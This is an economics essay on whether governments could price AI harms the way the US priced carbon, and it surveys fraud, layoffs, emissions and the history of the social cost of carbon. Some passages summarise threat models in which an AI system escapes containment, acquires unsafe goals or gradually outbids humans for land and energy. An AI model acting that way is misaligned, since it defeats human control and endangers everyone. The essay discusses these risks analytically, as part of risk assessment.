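Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed assessments a developer has published of catastrophic risk from its own models. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests partly on the claim that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", but a reader can't convert that into a change in p. If one analyst takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, their charges will differ by a factor of 100.

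In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

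A risk estimate that is low because a model has limited capability stops applying when the company trains a stronger one, so a regulator setting a price couldn't use it in projections to 2100, as a modeler can with climate sensitivity. The reviewers also worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

METR had much better access for a November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI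 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, anyone can reanalyze the temperature record, and Cooper and colleagues could correct the Pliocene estimates only because other scientists had published them.

### Which harms could get a damage relation?

Cybercrime and fraud are the best candidates. They happen often, they caused measurable losses before AI, and those losses are already measured in money. A regulator could start with rough estimates from experts and correct them each year.

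Lost wages need a different method from attack scenarios. Economists could use payroll records to compare earnings in places and occupations where AI spreads quickly with earnings where it spreads slowly, much as DSCIM's researchers compare hot and cool years. The resulting relation between AI use and earnings would need frequent revision as the technology changed.

The risk of biological attacks is harder to estimate because they are so rare. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk. The same reasoning gives only a very weak limit for extinction. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and even that assumes that future models are no more dangerous than past ones.

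For extinction, then, any number rests on judgment about events that have never happened. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, tried to make that judgment more orderly. They list six conditions that must all hold:

- An AI can improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- People build one that does.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
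- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

They left out the probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 1.6 percent. Researchers can test some of these conditions on today's models, for example by checking whether an AI can escape from a sealed computer system. Whether that system would contain a much more capable AI is still a matter of judgment.

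## Which AI harms resemble climate damage, and which do not?

Lost wages and higher electricity bills resemble carbon damage much more closely than extinction does. Extinction would not be much like carbon damage even if we could reliably estimate how one more training run changes its probability.

| | Carbon damage | Gradual AI harm | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | Mostly poor people and later generations | Particular groups, such as translators | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |
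| Does anyone gain? | Yes, the people who use the fuel | Yes, shareholders and customers | Nobody, though developers may profit until it happens |
| Can the losers be compensated? | In principle, but rarely in practice | Often, at least in part | No |
| Can people observe the harm and correct it? | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if someone keeps records | Only by acting beforehand |
| Can richer descendants absorb it? | Partly | Yes, if they share in the gains | There are no descendants |
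| Can anyone trace it to one more unit? | Yes, to a ton | Easily for electricity, less easily for jobs | Only by estimating a change in p |

Carbon emissions and gradual AI harms both create winners and losers. *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate change* (Tol, 2026) calls climate change a transfer from poor to rich, because the rich have emitted most of the greenhouse gases and the poor suffer most of the damage. Schelling, an economist, asked whether rich countries had better ways to help the poor than cutting emissions. His question also applies to a translator who loses her job to a chatbot. A government could slow the spread of chatbots, or let them spread and compensate her out of the gains.

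Governments can also correct a gradual harm as they learn more about it. Ohio regulators didn't want households to pay for grid capacity that data centers reserve but never use, so they now require large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. Critics have found flaws in the rule, according to Faivre and Cen, but regulators can revise it.

Money is a poor remedy for some gradual harms. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes are a suitable response to discrimination or the loss of privacy, which violate people's rights. Few people would accept a fee that let a company keep rejecting job applicants because of their race.

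### Lost jobs

A worker who loses her job spends less, which hurts companies that had nothing to do with the layoff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect. In the model, several identical companies sell to the same customers, and each decides how many of its jobs to automate. They automate the easiest jobs first, so each additional job costs more to automate.

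Suppose a job pays $50,000 and AI can do it for $15,000. The worker recovers 30 percent of her lost wages, for example through a new job, and she would have spent half of her income on the industry's products. Automating her job saves her employer $35,000 a year but reduces the industry's sales by:

0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500

If there are ten companies, her employer loses only $1,750 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $15,750. The model's corrective tax on each automated job equals the rivals' loss:

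tax = ℓ · (1 − 1/N)

Here ℓ is the industry's lost sales per job and N is the number of companies. The table assumes that the cost of automating the next job rises by $700 with each percent of jobs already automated.

| | No tax | Tax of $15,750 per automated job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 47.5% | 25% |
| Wages lost, per original job | $16,625 | $8,750 |
| Gain in profit, per original job | $416 | $2,188 |

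The last row assumes that the government returns the tax revenue to the companies. Both workers and owners are better off with the tax. The companies can't get the same result by agreeing to hold back, because each would earn more by breaking the agreement, whatever the others did.

Other popular policies don't change this incentive. A universal basic income would raise living standards, but a company would save just as much by automating a job. A proportional tax on profits doesn't help, since the choice that maximizes profit before the tax also maximizes it after. Retraining reduces the problem, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If they ended up earning more than before, companies would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation.

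The weakest part of the argument is the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In the example above, the externality disappears if owners spend half of their income on those products, as workers do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly reply that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers, but even that smaller share would reduce the tax.

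The model also measures welfare by adding up wages and profits in money. Companies in the basic model produce the same amount whether or not they automate, so lower spending leads to lower prices. Lower prices hurt sellers but help everyone who still has money to spend, and the model leaves out that benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point for AI that raises output. The $15,750 is therefore a loss to rival companies, not to society as a whole, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as equivalent to the SCC. The loss to workers is a better reason to act, and the model includes a further cut in automation if the government gives weight to workers' incomes.

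Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose evidence runs to early 2026, report that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that AI was named as a main reason in more than half of the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. A company's own explanation for a layoff is weak evidence, since blaming AI may sound better than admitting that it hired too many people. The clearest sign of the problem the model describes would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement had not yet reached the scale at which this would show up.

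### Paying the people who lose

Compensating workers requires tax revenue, and governments now raise much of it from wages. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, a 25 percent tax on wages raises 15 percent of national income. If their share falls to 20 percent, the same tax raises only 5 percent, at a time when more people need help.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider how governments should respond if machines can eventually do almost all valuable work. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes at first, because people who live off shares still buy things and would pay the tax even if nobody earned a wage. Taxing robots or computing power at this stage would discourage useful investment, although a tax on AI services that households buy would work like any other consumption tax.

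In a later stage, AI systems might use most of the economy's resources, for example to build more data centers, and human consumption would become too small a part of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting, because any AI capital it takes today can no longer grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. A more patient society would tax less at first and leave more capital to grow.

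This advice is consistent with the case for an automation tax, because a consumption tax has a different purpose. Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise money with the least damage, and explicitly leave out taxes that correct externalities, including extinction risk. A government could use a corrective tax to slow harmful automation and still need a consumption tax to support people without work.

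### AI's carbon emissions

The ordinary SCC already covers carbon dioxide from data centers. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE-2023, a model used to calculate the SCC. In their version, DICE-AI, AI speeds up growth and uses a lot of energy, but also helps people cut emissions and adapt to warming.

The table compares a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it starts a new industrial revolution. Both cases assume weak climate policies like today's.

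| | DICE without AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, in billions of tons | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| SCC in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| SCC in 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |

Modest AI lowers the SCC even though it raises emissions, because Ye and colleagues assume that it makes people less vulnerable to warming. Without that assumption, the SCC in 2050 would be $171, slightly higher than it would be without AI. In the industrial revolution case, the extra emissions outweigh any help with adaptation. The world is also much richer by then, which raises the damage in dollars.

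A tax on data centers' emissions alone would miss much of the increase AI causes. In the modest case, computing adds 9.9 billion tons of emissions a year by 2100, and faster growth in the rest of the economy adds 12.8 billion, though useful applications of AI offset part of the increase. A carbon tax covers both sources without anyone having to decide which emissions AI caused. With weak policies, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the other. With the carbon tax that DICE-AI recommends, they cancel less than 4 percent in the modest case and little more than 1 percent in the other.

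The tax doesn't slow AI development in the model either. Unchecked warming makes AI investment less profitable, so the best level of investment is higher with a good climate policy than without one.

These results depend on two assumed growth paths, and nobody knows which is more accurate. DICE-AI also ignores the distribution of income, so a dollar gained by an AI company's shareholder offsets a dollar lost by a farmer whose crop has failed.

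### Two ways to weight a loss

Modelers who divide the world into regions have to decide how to weigh a rich shareholder's wellbeing against a poor farmer's. If they simply add up everyone's wellbeing, the model recommends moving huge sums to poor regions, because a dollar does more good there. Nordhaus and others considered such transfers politically unrealistic, so they used Negishi weights to prevent them in RICE, the regional version of DICE.

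A Negishi weight is inversely proportional to marginal utility. With an η of 1, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes $80,000 a year as to someone who consumes $20,000, so the richer person's wellbeing gets four times the weight. A dollar then counts the same whoever receives it, and the model shows no gain from redistributing today's income. Equity weighting, which raised Bressler's SCC so much, does not offset these differences in marginal utility, so a poor person's dollar counts for more.

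Suppose one more unit of some AI activity does $100 of harm, split between a poor group that consumes $20,000 per person and a rich group that consumes $80,000 per person. The table shows the price of that unit, measured by what a dollar is worth to the rich group.

| Who bears the $100 of harm | Negishi weights | Equity weights, η = 1 | Equity weights, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor group $80, rich group $20 | $100 | $340 | $1,300 |
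| Poor group $20, rich group $80 | $100 | $160 | $400 |

Negishi weights give the same price no matter who is harmed, but with equity weights the price more than doubles or triples when most of the harm shifts to the poor group.

A higher price doesn't always justify a stricter rule. If the harm falls mainly on the poor group and preventing it costs the rich group $150, the rule fails with Negishi weights but passes with equity weights and an η of 1. If companies pass the whole $150 on to the poor group through higher prices, the equity-weighted cost rises to $600 and the rule fails with those weights too. A direct government payment of $80 to the poor group, funded by the rich group, would be cheaper than the rule, but only if the government actually made it.

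Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, finds the same ambiguity for carbon in theory. In the RICE model, counting everyone's wellbeing equally raises the best uniform carbon price by about 15 percent. If carbon prices can be higher in rich countries than in poor ones, total emissions are 21 percent lower than with Negishi weights. Much of the effect on the uniform price comes from Africa, which has the highest marginal damage and the fastest population growth.

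Lang also repeats the old objection that a model using Negishi weights adjusts for income when it compares years but not when it compares regions. EPA's method does the same. This inconsistency is hard to defend ethically, although the weights are still useful for predicting what markets will do.

*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Gordon and Kotchen, January 2026 draft) argues that Negishi weights also involve a choice about rights. Suppose a data center will do $100 of harm to a town and could prevent it for $60. Prevention is efficient whoever pays. If the town has a right to be free of the harm, the company pays the $60. If the company has a right to cause the harm, the town has to pay the company to prevent it. The paper derives a set of weights from each rule, called "polluter pays" and "beneficiary pays", and shows that Negishi weights implicitly mix the two kinds of rights. All three sets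 of weights lead to efficient outcomes, so an economist can't choose among them on grounds of efficiency. A regulator can't use efficiency to decide whether workers should have a claim on the company that automates their jobs, either.

### Who pays when everyone would die?

Weights matter much less for extinction, because both groups lose everything. Suppose each person's value of a statistical life (VSL) is 200 times her yearly consumption, so she would give up 0.02 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. That is $16 for a rich person and $4 for a poor one. Now suppose a safety program removes that risk at a cost of $20 for each pair of one rich and one poor person.

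| Who pays | Rich person's net gain | Poor person's net gain | Total with Negishi weights | Total with equity weights, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each in proportion to income | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each pays $10 | $6 | −$6 | $0 | −$18 |
| The rich person pays $20 | −$4 | $4 | $0 | $12 |

If everyone pays in proportion to income, each person pays exactly what the safety is worth to her. A cheaper program would benefit both people and a more expensive one would hurt both, so any set of positive weights would lead to the same decision. The weights can matter under a flat charge, because the poor person pays more than the program is worth to her. Equity weights are therefore a reason to fund safety through a progressive tax or a charge on AI companies, but they have little bearing on how bad extinction is.

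They also can't replace a view about population, because people who never exist have no income to base a weight on.

### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could build up as slowly as lost wages and become as permanent as extinction. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Workers can strike, and a government that ruins its citizens loses its tax revenue.

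As AI does more of the work, people lose the leverage their work gave them. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't. The growing AI industry can spend its profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. Each loss of influence makes the next one more likely, even if no AI system is trying to take power.

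In the milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Labor's share of US GDP has stayed close to 60 percent for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions without working, although they live in countries that still depend on workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a research guide, lists modeling the process as work economists still have to do.

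If people are in danger of losing control of the economy, an economist using the carbon method could easily miss it. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while the share that people control fell from 100 percent to 1 percent, they would still consume ten times as much as before. A model that measures wellbeing by consumption would count this as an enormous improvement. It would also discount any later losses more heavily, because people would be richer. Yet money couldn't make up for losing the power to decide what the economy is for.

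Methods for pricing extinction don't help price the milder outcome in which nobody dies but humanity loses influence. Equity weights compare people with one another, so they don't capture a loss of influence that everyone shares.

Pricing each small step would be difficult for a different reason. When one company lets an AI system choose its suppliers, humanity loses almost no influence, and the company can reverse that decision next year. The harm comes from millions of such decisions that reinforce one another until people can't reverse them. A tax could in principle cover each decision's share of that risk, but nobody has a measure of human influence or knows how close these decisions are to becoming irreversible.

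Compensation is also unreliable here because it depends on a government that still answers to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent people it no longer needs. The tax on AI capital that Korinek and Lockwood propose for the later stage could create such a state. Their consumption tax would be safer in this respect because its revenue depends on people having money to spend.

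## How did the US government set its carbon figure, and why was it dropped?

Between 2010 and 2025, federal officials valued a ton of carbon dioxide at anywhere from $1 to $190. New research explains part of the change. Much of the rest came from choices about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount them, both of which a president can reverse by executive order.

| Date | Central value per ton | Discount rate | Whose losses | Legal basis |
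|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No common value | Varied | Varied | Appeals court ruling |
| 2010 | $26 | 3% | Global | Executive Order 12866 |
| 2013 | $43 | 3% | Global | Executive Order 12866 |
| 2015 | $42 | 3% | Global | Executive Order 12866 |
| 2017–2020 | $8 or $1 | 3% or 7% | US only | Executive Order 13783 |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Global | Executive Order 13990 |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% at the start | Global | EPA report for a methane rule |
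| 2025 | None | – | US only, if a law requires any analysis | Executive Order 14154 and memo M-25-27 |

(The values are for a ton emitted in 2020, except $8 and $1, which come from a 2019 power plant rule. Those two are in 2016 dollars, the values from 2010 to 2015 are in 2007 dollars, and the last two are in 2020 dollars.)

### "We fail to see the difference"

The Ninth Circuit's 2008 ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* concerned fuel economy standards for light trucks, which include many SUVs. Officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had tightened the standards until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth, so every benefit they left out made the standards weaker. They counted crashes and noise and considered the effect on car sales and jobs, but gave carbon dioxide no value because published estimates varied so widely.

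The government's lawyer argued that assigning no value was different from assigning zero, but the judges wrote, "We fail to see the difference." The lawyer also admitted that the lowest estimate in the range was $3 per ton of carbon, or about 80 cents per ton of carbon dioxide. Several groups, and a National Academy of Sciences committee that NHTSA relied on for other purposes, had recommended $50 per ton of carbon, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. That figure would have added about 15 cents to the value of each gallon of gasoline saved.

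The judges held that officials who set a standard by comparing costs and benefits can't ignore a major benefit that researchers have already estimated. The court didn't choose a figure or order every agency to price carbon. In an earlier case about a waste incinerator, the same court had let EPA ignore the possible benefits of recycling because the challengers had "no hard evidence" that recycling would reduce the pollution.

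Agencies at first picked their own numbers, which ranged from $0 to $68 a ton. The Department of Transportation used $2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and EPA published preliminary values of $40 and $68 at different discount rates.

### An average of three models

In 2009 the White House's economic advisers and budget office set up the Interagency Working Group (IWG) to agree on common values for the social cost of carbon. Its legal basis was President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, under which agencies may adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. The group started with an interim value of $19, halfway between published averages of $5 and $33.

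The government replaced this a year later, in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010). Officials ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same range of climate sensitivities, projections of income, population and emissions, and discount rates. They left the rest of each model unchanged, including its damage function, and gave the three models equal weight. For a ton emitted in 2010, the average estimate was $21 at a 3 percent discount rate, $35 at 2.5 percent and $5 at 5 percent. They included a fourth value, $65, the 95th percentile at 3 percent, to represent unusually bad outcomes.

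The models behind the averages disagreed widely. At low levels of warming, DICE's damage estimate was about as high as the 95th percentile of PAGE's estimates, while FUND's was well below PAGE's 5th percentile. In FUND, slight warming could leave the world better off. Weighting the models equally let the officials avoid deciding which was right. They conceded that they knew of no better method, short of starting their own research program.

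They also warned that the values were for rules with a small effect on world emissions, and declined to say whether agencies should use them for rules with a larger effect. They rejected equity weighting for domestic rules and set a goal of revisiting the figures within two years.

The IWG's *Technical Support Document* (2013) raised the central value for 2020 from $26 to $43 a ton. The officials kept their discount rates, projections and climate sensitivities, so the whole increase came from new versions of the three models. In DICE, the ocean now absorbed carbon more slowly, which left more of it in the air. FUND's developers had limited how much people could save on heating in a warmer world, which accounted for a significant part of that model's increase. A rule that prevented 10 million tons of emissions at a cost of $300 million, or $30 a ton, would have failed a cost-benefit test before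 the update and passed it afterward, because of changes that few people outside the field would have noticed.

The IWG's *Technical Support Document* (2015) revised the value again, to $42. According to a chronology from Harvard Law School, the IWG improved how it presented uncertainty in August 2016 and added values for methane and nitrous oxide that year. That August, another appeals court upheld the Department of Energy's use of the SCC in a rule on refrigerators.

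### What the National Academies wanted changed

The IWG had meanwhile asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, to review its method. In January 2016 the reviewers recommended against a quick update. Their final report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), called for a new framework instead.

The main proposal was to replace whole models with the four separate modules that EPA later used. Specialists could then work on the part they knew best, and officials could swap out one module and see how much that alone changed the SCC. This was difficult in 2013, when three teams had each changed several things at once.

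The reviewers also wanted a single climate model. The IWG had given DICE, PAGE and FUND the same climate sensitivities, but each model still calculated in its own way how much of a ton stays in the air and how fast the planet warms. The same ton could therefore cause different amounts of warming in different models. With a common climate module, any remaining differences in their damage estimates would come from the damage functions.

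Each module was supposed to quantify its uncertainty and pass it on to the next. In the IWG's runs, most of PAGE's inputs were ranges of possible values, whereas most of DICE's were single numbers. The spread of the combined results therefore understated the uncertainty in some of the inputs.

The reviewers recommended linking the discount rate to economic growth, as the Ramsey rule does. Suppose consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year in one projection and 1 percent in another. With the values of δ and η that EPA later adopted, the discount rate is about 2.7 percent in the first and 1.4 percent in the second. A $1 million loss in 100 years is then valued today at $69,000 in the first and $237,000 in the second. At a fixed 3 percent, it is valued at about $50,000 in both, even though losing a dollar hurts poor people more than rich people.

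Finally, the reviewers wanted updates on a regular schedule. The IWG had promised to keep its figures current, but had left most of its own assumptions unchanged since 2010.

### How $42 became $1

Officials had no time to act on this advice. On March 28, 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the IWG and withdrew its estimates. Agencies that still wanted to value emissions had to follow Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 instructions on cost-benefit analysis, which meant focusing on effects within the United States and using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

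EPA analysts made those two changes but otherwise kept similar models and assumptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) lists their estimates in a 2019 power plant rule as $8 at a 3 percent discount rate and $1 at 7 percent. The IWG's $42, also calculated at 3 percent, was worth about $48 in the same dollars. So leaving out foreign damage cut the figure by a factor of about six, and the higher discount rate cut it by another factor of eight.

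For a rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions, the benefit falls from $480 million to $80 million and then to $10 million, without any new finding about the climate.

The 7 percent rate is very hard to defend for damage that lasts for centuries. At that rate, $1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth about $1,150 today. The National Academies had just concluded that Circular A-4 didn't deal adequately with such long periods, and 7 percent is far above the median answer in the survey by Drupp and colleagues.

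The lower values helped the administration justify repealing or weakening several rules, but not every agency adopted them. In January 2020 the Department of Energy issued efficiency standards that largely followed the IWG's approach, including its global values, and defended them at length.

### Should a government count damage abroad?

The choice between counting global and domestic damage is harder. Circular A-4 made analysis of foreign effects optional, and the US government usually has to show its citizens what they get for their money. In 2010 the IWG argued for treating carbon differently because a ton emitted in Ohio does damage all over the world, and because the United States can't stop climate change unless other countries also cut their emissions.

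Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each ton of carbon dioxide does $5 of damage in each, or $50 in total. If every government counts only its own losses, none will spend more than $5 to avoid a ton. If all count the full $50, each pays more for its own cuts but gains from everyone else's, and all ten are better off. But if only one government uses $50, its citizens may pay up to $50 to avoid a ton that would do them $5 of damage.

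The self-interested case for a global figure depends on how far other countries respond to what the United States does. The IWG pointed to American efforts to win international agreements but didn't estimate their effect, and critics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. The moral case, that people shouldn't harm foreigners without counting the harm, doesn't depend on reciprocity. I find it more convincing, though it is a view about what Americans owe other people, which economic models can't settle.

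A domestic figure isn't easy to calculate either. With FUND, the IWG found that 7 to 10 percent of the benefit of cutting emissions went to the United States. If losses were proportional to national income, the US share would be about 23 percent. The IWG called these shares "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative", partly because FUND ignored how damage abroad can hurt Americans, such as through migration and political instability. Applying them to EPA's later figure of $190 would give a domestic SCC of $13 to $44. Someone who cares only about Americans therefore has a reason to lower the figure but not to drop it altogether.

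### From $51 to $190

President Biden restored the IWG on his first day in office, January 20, 2021. A month later it published an interim value of $51, the old $42 adjusted for inflation. Final values were due by January 2022, but the group was still working on them at the end of 2023.

Two groups of states sued over the interim values. In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana barred agencies from using them and ordered a return to estimates based on domestic damage and the earlier discount rates. An appeals court suspended that order a month later. That court and another appeals court eventually dismissed the two cases because the states lacked standing, meaning they couldn't show that the estimates themselves had injured them. The courts therefore never decided whether a president may set such a figure without Congress. In October 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal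 in one of the cases.

EPA published its own estimates, built from the new modules, in late 2023. For a ton emitted in 2030, at a 2.5 percent discount rate, the IWG's value was $89 and EPA's was $140. The better science and a discount rate that varied with growth accounted for this $51 increase. Lowering the starting rate to 2 percent added another $90, bringing EPA's value to $230.

The White House budget office also revised Circular A-4 that year to recommend a 2 percent discount rate for long-term effects and support counting global climate damage. But in December the IWG told agencies to use whichever estimates they thought best for the purpose. Agencies had also chosen their own values before officials met fourteen years earlier to agree on a common one.

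### The end of the federal figure

President Trump disbanded the IWG a second time on January 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), withdrew all of the IWG's estimates, restored the 2003 version of Circular A-4 as the standard for valuing emissions, and told EPA to consider removing the SCC from every federal decision. The order criticized the calculation for poor science, politicization and "the absence of a foundation in legislation," and argued that the SCC could increase environmental harm by driving production to less efficient energy producers abroad.

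Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, turned this into instructions in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), known as memo M-25-27. He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, to do the minimum it demands, and to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. He expected the cases in which agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none." If a court requires officials to estimate the tons emitted, they should still not convert them into dollars. If an appeals court finds that a statute requires dollar values, they should ask the Department of Justice about nonacquiescence, the practice of declining to treat such a ruling as binding in other cases.

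In February 2026 EPA went further and repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. On September 14 it repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) argues that the 2024 standards relied on carbon capture technology that isn't available at the necessary scale, and that Congress never authorized the agency to regulate power plants because of global climate change. The agency projects that the September repeal will save $310 billion.

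At $190 a ton, about 1.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide would cause $310 billion in damage. Leaving aside other pollution and the timing of the emissions, the repeal would pass a cost-benefit test at that price only if it added less carbon dioxide than that. With no price on carbon, it would pass no matter how much it added.

EPA also argues that even eliminating all carbon dioxide from US power plants would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate. By the IPCC's estimate, 1.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.0007°C, too little for anyone to notice. But that warming would affect billions of people for centuries, and the SCC exists to add up small harms of this kind.

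Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing the vehicle and power plant rules gives up health and climate benefits worth more than five times the savings. For power plants, the health losses alone are more than double EPA's estimated savings. Those health losses come from ordinary air pollution such as soot and ozone, so this repeal's losses would exceed its savings even if carbon dioxide did no damage. The estimates depend on the value given to each death and on a model of how power companies and drivers will respond over several decades.

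The repeals may not be final. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, has joined a suit over the endangerment finding and filed another over the power plant standards. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, NRDC staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse the EPA of hiding the full cost of the repeals.

These orders don't bind the states, some of which have used the SCC in their own rules. Pope (2026) reported in October, in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon. A state can use the figure to choose between power plants within its borders, but it can't restore a federal standard.

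### Is an uncertain figure worse than none?

Clark's main argument is that the uncertainties are too great. He lists eight, including future population, economic growth, new technology and the right discount rate. He thinks that comparing such uncertain amounts with "more concrete costs and benefits" would mislead the public. Most of the uncertainties he lists are real, and earlier estimates of the SCC often understated them. His first item, whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, is much weaker, given the evidence behind the IPCC's estimates.

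In 2008, the judges rejected much the same argument about uncertainty from NHTSA's officials. Uncertainty about the damage is a good reason to publish a range and test whether a decision changes within it, but not to act as if the damage were zero, unless zero is a reasonable estimate. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Friedman of the *New York Times* that policies can assume climate change will have no impacts, "but that does not make it so." The costs of regulation are also less concrete than Clark suggests. EPA's case for the September repeal includes a forecast that power plants' use of coal will increase production for them more than tenfold.

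A better argument for having no figure is that the official one might be badly wrong. Michaels and Knappenberger, in comments published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the IWG had ignored so much new evidence that agencies would do better to use no value. According to testimony from the Cato Institute, the group received 140 sets of substantive comments and adopted none. If the true damage had been less than $21 a ton, zero would have been closer to the truth than $42. But the testimony concluded that a more open process would have produced a lower value, which is a reason to correct the figure rather than drop it. Later evidence has mostly supported a higher value, since the IPCC has raised the lower end of its range for climate sensitivity and EPA's newer methods give higher damage estimates.

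The hardest complaint for defenders to answer is that Congress never voted on the SCC. The officials who set it made choices about foreigners and future generations that voters could reasonably expect their representatives to make. Abolishing it by executive order also bypasses Congress, so the next president can bring it back in a day, as Biden did. Congress could end this by writing into law either a value or a method and a schedule for updating it, but so far it has left the choice to the president.

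## Could a government set an official price for AI risk in the same way?

A government could start on a rough official price for AI-assisted fraud, but it would have to leave most of the calculation for extinction blank. The National Academies' 2017 plan for the social cost of carbon (SCC) helps show which parts are missing, because it divides the work into four modules that separate groups of specialists can complete.

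Developing the inputs for these modules took years even for carbon, and much of the work happened outside government. Resources for the Future (RFF) and the University of California, Berkeley, began a joint project in 2017, with contributors from four other universities, and published the GIVE model in 2022. RFF's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a letter to EPA, lists the inputs to each module. The table compares them with the best inputs available for AI.

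| Module | What fills it for carbon | Best existing input for AI | Who produces it | State for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections | Ranges for population, income and emissions | Capability scores and records of use | Epoch AI, METR, AI companies | Partial |
| From activity to hazard | A simple climate model | Attack models and uplift studies | SaferAI, AI companies, government testers | Partial for cyberattacks, missing for extinction |
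| From hazard to loss | Damage functions for deaths, crops, energy and coasts | Fraud losses, payroll records, the value of a statistical life (VSL) | Insurers, statistics offices, regulators | Ready for fraud and wages, partial for extinction |
| Discounting | A 2 percent starting rate that varies with growth | The same rate, plus a value for existence | Economists for the rate, no official body for the value | Rate ready, value missing |

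### Filling the modules

For the first module, officials would need a range of forecasts of what AI models will be able to do and how widely people will use them. Researchers can extend the trend in capability scores, but use is harder to forecast. Use also affects harm, because a model that answers customers' questions does less harm when it fails than the same model with access to a bank's payment system. AI companies know much more than outsiders about how customers use their products.

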